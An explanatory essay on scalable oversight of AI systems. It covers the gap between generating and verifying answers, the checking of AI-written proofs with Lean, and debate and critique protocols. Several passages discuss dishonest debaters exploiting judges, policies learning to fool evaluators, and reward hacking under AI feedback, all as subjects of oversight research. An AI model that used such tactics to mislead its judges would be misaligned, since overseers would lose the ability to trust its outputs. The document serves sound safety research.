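The labellers were generalists who judged responses to the kind of requests that users sent to InstructGPT, so their advantage may be very different for a long proof or a security review. It may also shrink when a policy learns what evaluators approve of. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, people became worse at judging programs after the policy was trained. Leike suggests relying on weak-to-strong generalization for tasks in which evaluation isn't easier than generation.

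He also says, as a personal example, that he probably wouldn't have thought of weak-to-strong generalization himself, but once Collin Burns had proposed it, the team quickly saw that it was worth pursuing. Evaluation was easier here, but the team was judging only whether the idea was promising. Finding out whether it can align a superhuman model would take years of experiments.

Language models seem to be worse at checking answers than at producing them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that models often produce a correct answer but can't identify it, which they call the generation-verification gap. In their tests of Meta's Llama models, they also recorded how often the most common of 100 answers to a question was correct.

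| Model and test | Correct answer among 100 | Most common answer correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, GPQA Diamond | 82.8% | 45.5% | 37.3 |
| 70 billion parameters, MATH500 | 98.6% | 82.3% | 16.3 |
| 8 billion parameters, GPQA Diamond | 95.2% | 30.7% | 64.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, MATH500 | 99.2% | 69.8% | 29.4 |

These gaps overstate how much better the models are at producing answers than at checking them. GPQA Diamond is multiple choice, so some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. Majority voting is also a poor stand-in for checking, since it only counts answers without examining them. On GPQA Diamond, voting improved on the larger model's single attempts by less than three points.

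Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which combines the verdicts of more than 30 reward models and other language models. Individually, these judges were right 43–62% of the time on GPQA Diamond. Their joint verdict was right 91% of the time when at least 20 of them agreed, and 48% of the time when they were evenly split. Weaver estimates each judge's reliability from how often it agrees with the others and weights its verdict accordingly. It chose the correct answer for 72.1% of the questions, closing about 71% of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection.

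Weaver's estimates assume that the judges' errors are independent given whether an answer is correct. If many judges miss the same kind of error, they will agree on the same wrong answers, and Weaver will count their agreement as evidence that they are reliable. The test answers also came from a model that nobody had trained to fool these judges.

Weaver's results are compatible with Leike's estimate because Leike compares what people can write with what they can evaluate, while Saad-Falcon and colleagues compare the best of a hundred attempts with the one a judge selects. A person could be much better at judging essays than at writing them and still often fail to pick the best of a hundred.

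### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematics ought to be one of the easiest fields to check, because a proof is supposed to contain all the evidence for its conclusion. In 2026, AI models began producing proofs faster than mathematicians could read them.

In February, OpenAI tried one of its models on First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several submitted solutions that had at first looked credible, and that proper vetting would take the experts days.

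A computer can do part of the checking if someone translates the proof into Lean. In August, OpenAI published ten results, each with a proof in Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computation needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for its Sol model. But Scientific American reported that experts who read the nearly 250-page paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. Lean checks whether a conclusion follows, not whether the idea is new or who deserves credit for it.

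On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), each selected result took, on average, computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the 372 groups averaged the same, the total is about 1,100 hours, which a company can spread over many machines. If a specialist needed a week to check each group, one person would need more than seven years to check them all.

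OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts.

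In late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

Some manuscripts are hard to check because they are badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered only seven relevant,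 and only one had a Lean proof.

These were open problems, so mathematicians would presumably find it much easier to check a solution than to discover one themselves. But the backlog depends on how fast people check solutions compared with how fast the model produces them. Sending back everything unclear, as the optimist suggested, would protect mathematicians from accepting wrong results but would also discard correct ones.

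Machine checking helps a lot with this imbalance. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to OpenAI's figures in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Formalizing and verifying the solution took about a fifth as long as developing it, and no human had to follow every step.

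People still had to find out what Lean had checked. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A reader who accepted the paper because of its Lean certificate would have relied on a check of a different proof.

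Outsiders can't yet check another result. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### What makes checking cheap

Lean saves so much work because the requirement is usually far shorter than the output. A theorem may take a page to state and a thousand pages to prove. A person has to read the statement and its definitions carefully, but can leave checking the proof to Lean. With ordinary software this advantage can disappear. One participant in the debate described hiring a contractor who returns a large amount of code. Formal tools could in principle check that the code does what the client wants, but specifying that precisely enough could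 take as much work as writing the code.

Producers can also make checking easier by limiting themselves to simple kinds of output. Many websites don't let visitors write HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of it is harmless. They offer a simpler format with fewer ways to cause harm. A supervisor could similarly require a model to write programs without certain features, or to attach a proof to each claim. Such requirements have drawbacks, as with the legibility tax in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, and some good outputs may not fit the permitted form.

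Being able to try an output safely helps in much the same way. A chip that fails a test can go back to the factory, but some faults show up only after years of use. Participants in the debate mentioned supersonic airliners and zeppelins, whose problems became clear only after people had built and operated them. A chair can seem comfortable in a shop and cause neck pain months later, and the buyer may not connect the two.

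How much a checker has to know also depends on what they are asked to judge. One programmer said he could usually review a colleague's finished feature much faster than he could build it. He would need to know the whole project plan to judge whether it was the right feature to build, and he would rather decide himself whether the project was right for the company than check someone else's decision. A checker could therefore be very accurate about whether code works but much less accurate about whether anyone should use it.

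Missing an occasional error matters less if errors do little harm and nobody is trying to hide them. But if safety depends on one property that is hard to check, such as whether a model is deceiving its developers, checking everything else well won't make up for missing a failure there. As one participant suggested, a developer can still study simpler forms of deception and stop using a training method that often produces them. This gives evidence about what the method tends to produce, but it doesn't prove that a particular model is honest.

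The classification experiments mostly use tasks from the favourable end of this range. To score a judge, researchers need items with known answers, so they choose questions that someone has already settled. Burns and colleagues made supervision difficult by using a weak supervisor, but their quiz questions still had short answers and clear criteria. Their datasets could not have included a research plan whose main fault would take five years to appear, because nobody could have labelled it.

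## Judges helped by critiques, debate and decomposition

If people can't find the flaws in an output themselves, they can have another AI system look for flaws and then rule on what it finds. This takes advantage of the asymmetry from the previous section: one serious flaw justifies rejection, but acceptance requires that there be none. If *h(x, y, c)* is 1 when objection *c* to output *y* is valid and 0 when it isn't, then

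$$v(x,y) = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad h(x,y,c) = 0 \ \text{ for every } c$$

Nobody can check every possible objection to a long program. When a critic raises objections, the judge rules only on those, and accepts the program if none of them is valid.

Suppose the critic finds a real flaw in a share *s* of the bad outputs, and the judge confirms a share *k* of these findings. If the judge rejects outputs only for confirmed flaws, the false acceptance rate is 1 − *sk*. With *s* = 90% and *k* = 95%, the judge accepts 14.5% of the bad outputs. If a tenth of all outputs are good, and the judge wrongly upholds an objection to 5% of those, then 42% of the accepted outputs are good. If a judge without a critic accepted the same share of good outputs and half of the bad ones, 17% of the accepted outputs would be good. But even a judge who confirmed every real flaw would accept the 10% of bad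 outputs in which the critic found nothing. How informative an acceptance is therefore depends on how well the critic searched, which the judge can't tell from the output.

### A debate about one wrong line

A critic can also narrow what the judge has to decide. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that calls a library. The code's author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

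Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on debates in which two copies of a model take turns making short statements and a person decides which gave the most useful true information. One wins and the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In a small example, a calculation starts with 7, and each of its eight lines doubles the previous number and subtracts 3. Alice makes a mistake in one line and ends with 1,043, while Bob says the answer is 1,027. The judge asks both for their number halfway through, then keeps halving the part that contains the disagreement instead of reading every line.

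| Line | Alice's number | Bob's number | Where the dispute must lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,043 | 1,027 | Lines 1–8 |
| 4 | 67 | 67 | Lines 5–8 |
| 6 | 263 | 259 | Lines 5–6 |
| 5 | 133 | 131 | Line 5 |

Alice and Bob agree on 67 for line 4, so the judge only has to work out that 2 × 67 − 3 is 131. If Alice had been right and Bob had lied, the same questions would have led to a line where Bob's number was wrong. A calculation with a million lines needs about 20 such questions.

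Debaters can name the line they dispute even in a written proof, which has no numbers to compare. In Irving and colleagues' example, one debater claims that Lemma 23.8, on page 1,729, is the first mistake. That debater therefore accepts everything before the lemma, so the opponent can use earlier results to defend it. The debate continues until they disagree about a single inference. The judge may not know the terms in it but may still see whether it follows from statements both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, and said that only experiments could show whether people can judge such inferences well enough.

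Debate could greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. Someone who judges each line correctly 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of judging 1,000 lines without an error, but in a debate they judge only one. However, a dishonest debater can put the mistake in a line that the judge is likely to get wrong, so the judge may be less accurate on the line that decides the debate than on typical lines.

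### What perfect debaters could settle

To see how far debate could in principle extend what a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, which is what "quickly" meant above for NP. Alone, *H* can answer only questions in P, the problems that programs can solve quickly. If one debater gives it a solution to check, it can answer questions in NP. With two debaters, Alice can propose a program and Bob can look for an input that crashes it. Alice wins if no such input exists, which she could not have shown with a single example.

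Longer debates alternate between the two sides. Alice can win if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

This means that for question *q* she has a first statement *x₀* such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until *H* decides in her favour. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE problem can take this alternating form.

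PSPACE includes counting problems like the one in the previous section, where someone claims that exactly 3,412,077 of 2⁴⁰ combinations satisfy a formula. Alice says how many of the satisfying combinations have the first variable true and how many have it false. If her total is wrong but the two numbers add up to it, at least one of them must also be wrong, and Bob says which. They then split that half by the second variable. After 40 rounds, a single combination is left, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

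The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, since Bob may have to count billions of solutions to know which half is wrong. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake about what it checks. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, and say that debate's usefulness rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which has to be tested in each setting.

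The halving method also needs each step to have a definite result. If a simulation includes random events, a dishonest debater can choose events that are each plausible but would almost never happen together.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, an image classifier trained on randomly chosen pixels.

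| What the judge sees | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate in which the liar can change its claim | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate in which the liar must commit to one digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The figures are the rates at which the judge was right or the honest debater won. The judge was the same within each column, so the rules of the debate account for all of the improvement. Testing the classifier on random pixels would not have revealed this improvement. But unlike debaters in a written debate, who can make false statements, these debaters could not fake a pixel.

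### Flaws that neither side can find

Perfect debaters would locate any mistake, but real ones may not. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Fast tests can reveal that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so Alice and Bob may both know that at least one of her ten claims is false, but neither knows which one.

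If one range contains the smaller factor and the rest contain none, Bob has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right range. Alice then divides that range into ten smaller ones. After three rounds, the chance that Bob's range still contains the factor is one in a thousand. He will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim, and the judge will correctly rule against him. Even perfect accuracy on single steps therefore isn't enough to make the right side win.

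Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes it as long, complicated chains of argument that the honest debater can't answer briefly. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose by itself in earlier debate experiments. The judge can't solve it by taking Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about any correct argument.

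In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities instead of just verdicts, so they could show when a debate had not helped them. As a fallback, a judge could decide only the debates in which one side had proved its case. This avoids confident mistakes but leaves many questions unanswered.

Another option is to make Alice write down an argument that a person could check in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates of this kind in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The honest side needs to simulate only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest opponent with exponentially more computing power, whereas in the original debate scheme it might have to simulate exponentially many. But for a large program, Alice would have to document every part in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

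### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues' newer method, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. It works roughly as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the main question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for it. Alice earns more if Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice divides her argument into smaller claims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
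3. Alice chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then divides that claim further.
4. At each stage, Alice gains if Bob's probabilities are inconsistent in the direction she named, and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction. For the last claim, the comparison is with a person's judgment.

In the prime number example, Bob can say that the number is not prime and that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. His answers are consistent if one of the ten ranges has a factor and he doesn't know which. Alice doesn't know either, so she will probably pick a range without a factor, where Bob's probability is off by only 10 points. She can't earn much from such a small error, and she has already lost the reward for agreeing with Bob about the main question.

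But Bob could give the same answers about a number that really is prime. An honest Alice would then find no claim on which he was off by more than 10 points. The method can't separate true from false arguments of this fragile kind, so it rejects both. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend too precisely on each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

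$$P(\text{conclusion is wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

The argument from ten ranges has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each range can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Suppose instead that two thirds of a large set of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the studies find this. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

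With *d* rounds of division, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on Alice's average reward. An honest Alice who knows the answer to every smaller claim, and whose argument is stable, earns at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

whatever Bob does. And whatever strategy Alice follows, some strategy for Bob limits her average reward to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

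where η can be as small as one likes if Bob has enough computing power. When η is small enough, Alice can't earn the honest reward unless she is nearly always right. The second bound holds even if her argument is unstable and nobody can locate its flaw. An early version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which a revision of July 2026 corrects.

The amount of computing Bob needs may be a problem. Its worst-case bound is proportional to 2^(3*q*)/η², where *q* is the number of parts Alice divides each claim into. For three parts, 2^(3*q*) is 512, and for ten it is about a billion. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the honest reward is only 1/256, so η has to be well below 0.004. Practical training might need much less computing than the bound, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave testing this to future experiments.

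The theorem also concerns averages over many questions, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer to a particular question. It assumes that the person judges the smallest claims correctly and that training finds the strategies it describes. Mathematical proofs, in which one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof, tend to be unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs with a program such as Lean and using debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

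### Critics in practice

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a second copy of the stronger model first decided whether it agreed with the solution, then argued its view. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

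The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The score here gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The table also shows how often the judge checked the solution for itself, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Stronger model / judge | Change in F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
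| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are within the noise, and the first shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it mostly did so by lowering the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points. The judges still rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the gain, and further rounds changed few verdicts.

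All the stronger models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this didn't predict where debate would help. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge tested the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. These conditions correspond to *s* and *k* in the calculation at the start of this section. The pattern is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs of models.

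This partly supports the classification argument. Comparing a critic's accuracy with the judge's on solutions with known labels gives useful evidence about whether the critic will help. But testing the judge alone in this way would not have revealed that gpt-oss-20B largely stops checking once it is given a critique.

People may respond differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge arguments about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the judges started with a mistaken view of the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing a single adviser, who might argue for either side, made no significant difference. Even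 after debate, accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

Weighted voting among several human judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate had mixed results for AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Adding more judges of the same kind therefore does not reliably help.

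Weak judges may do better if the models cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two models work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus, which the judge then checks. Compared with debate, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average, but the two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used only one pair of advising models, and a consensus would offer little protection if both models were deceptive.

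Unlike these experiments, which used debate only to judge outputs, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains the debaters on the verdicts. One model writes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and a judge model rules. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that debate training leads to less exploitation of the judge than ordinary training on an AI model's ratings. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge. A critic seems to make overoptimization harder without preventing it.

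### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge may reject a bad program because of a harmless line and never notice the real bug. This counts as a success in an accuracy test. But if developers train a policy on such verdicts, the policy may learn to change the harmless line and keep the bug.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested the two abilities separately. They collected long solutions that experts had either confirmed as correct or marked with specific errors. Models had to classify each solution as correct or incorrect and describe what was wrong with the incorrect ones. Another language model then compared their explanations with the experts'. The table gives the best result by any model on each measure.

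| Material | Correct or flawed (F1) | Real error identified |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
| Questions about mathematical theorems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments with the right conclusion but faulty reasons | not tested | 40% |

The two columns use different measures, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. Comparing models within each column is more informative. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying why. A developer choosing a judge by its verdicts alone would have seen little difference between the three.

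The last row matters most for debate and critiques, because a critic can reach the right conclusion with a bad argument. Even the best model found the real problem in 40% of these arguments. Human experts found it in 26%, so some of the disagreement probably comes from unclear cases rather than missed errors. Recchia and colleagues didn't test any oversight method, but researchers could use their datasets to check whether critics win by finding real flaws or by sounding convincing.

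### A weak critic instead of a weak judge

Most of these methods give a weak judge a strong assistant. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* reverses the roles, because a weak model's labels and final judgments may be unreliable on work it can't do itself. The strong model writes an answer, the weak model comments on it, and the strong model revises it. Even a comment that only hints at a missing condition, without identifying the error, may be enough if it doesn't mislead.

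With a 14-billion-parameter strong model and a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, this raised accuracy on an instruction-following test from 61.6% to 72.1%, but on difficult science questions only from 50.5% to 52.0%. Some of the improvement may come just from the chance to revise. When the researchers gave the strong model 16 attempts at each instruction task, it produced at least one correct answer on 77.8% of tasks without critiques and 90.8% with them. It still reached 88.0% when they deliberately reused a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where they could find one. On the science questions, the model did slightly worse with a critique chosen this way than with none.

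The researchers then trained the strong model to answer as if it had received a helpful critique. Its average accuracy rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7% on the instructions and from 38.2% to 42.7% on science. The science figure had fallen to 39.3% by the end of training, so the method also needs a way to decide when to stop training.

The classification argument still applies to this form of supervision, because training depends on verdicts even though the supervision itself doesn't consist of them. The researchers kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, which they could tell because they had the right answers. The method reduces what the weak model has to know, but without those answers, the researchers would need a reliable judge to choose the critiques.

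### What the final decision depends on

These procedures can all end with someone accepting or rejecting an output, and a defender of the classification argument can again treat the extra material as part of the judge's input. If *τ* is a debate transcript, the judge learns *v(x, y, τ)* instead of *v(x, y)*, which is still classification.

But capable models write the transcript, and they may be trying to win. Testing the judge on a fixed set of transcripts would show how well it handles old arguments, but debaters trained against that judge would look for new ones. In the prime number example, even a judge with no exploitable errors reaches the wrong verdict, because Bob can't find the false claim. The experiment with handwritten digits shows that changing the rules can help even if the judge stays the same.

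Burns and colleagues showed their judges a question and an answer, with nobody to point out a flaw or defend a mistake. The same judges might therefore do better with a good critic, or worse against a persuasive opponent, than their measured accuracy suggests. To find out, researchers would need to test the whole procedure, using outputs whose flaws they already know and training some debaters to mislead the judge.
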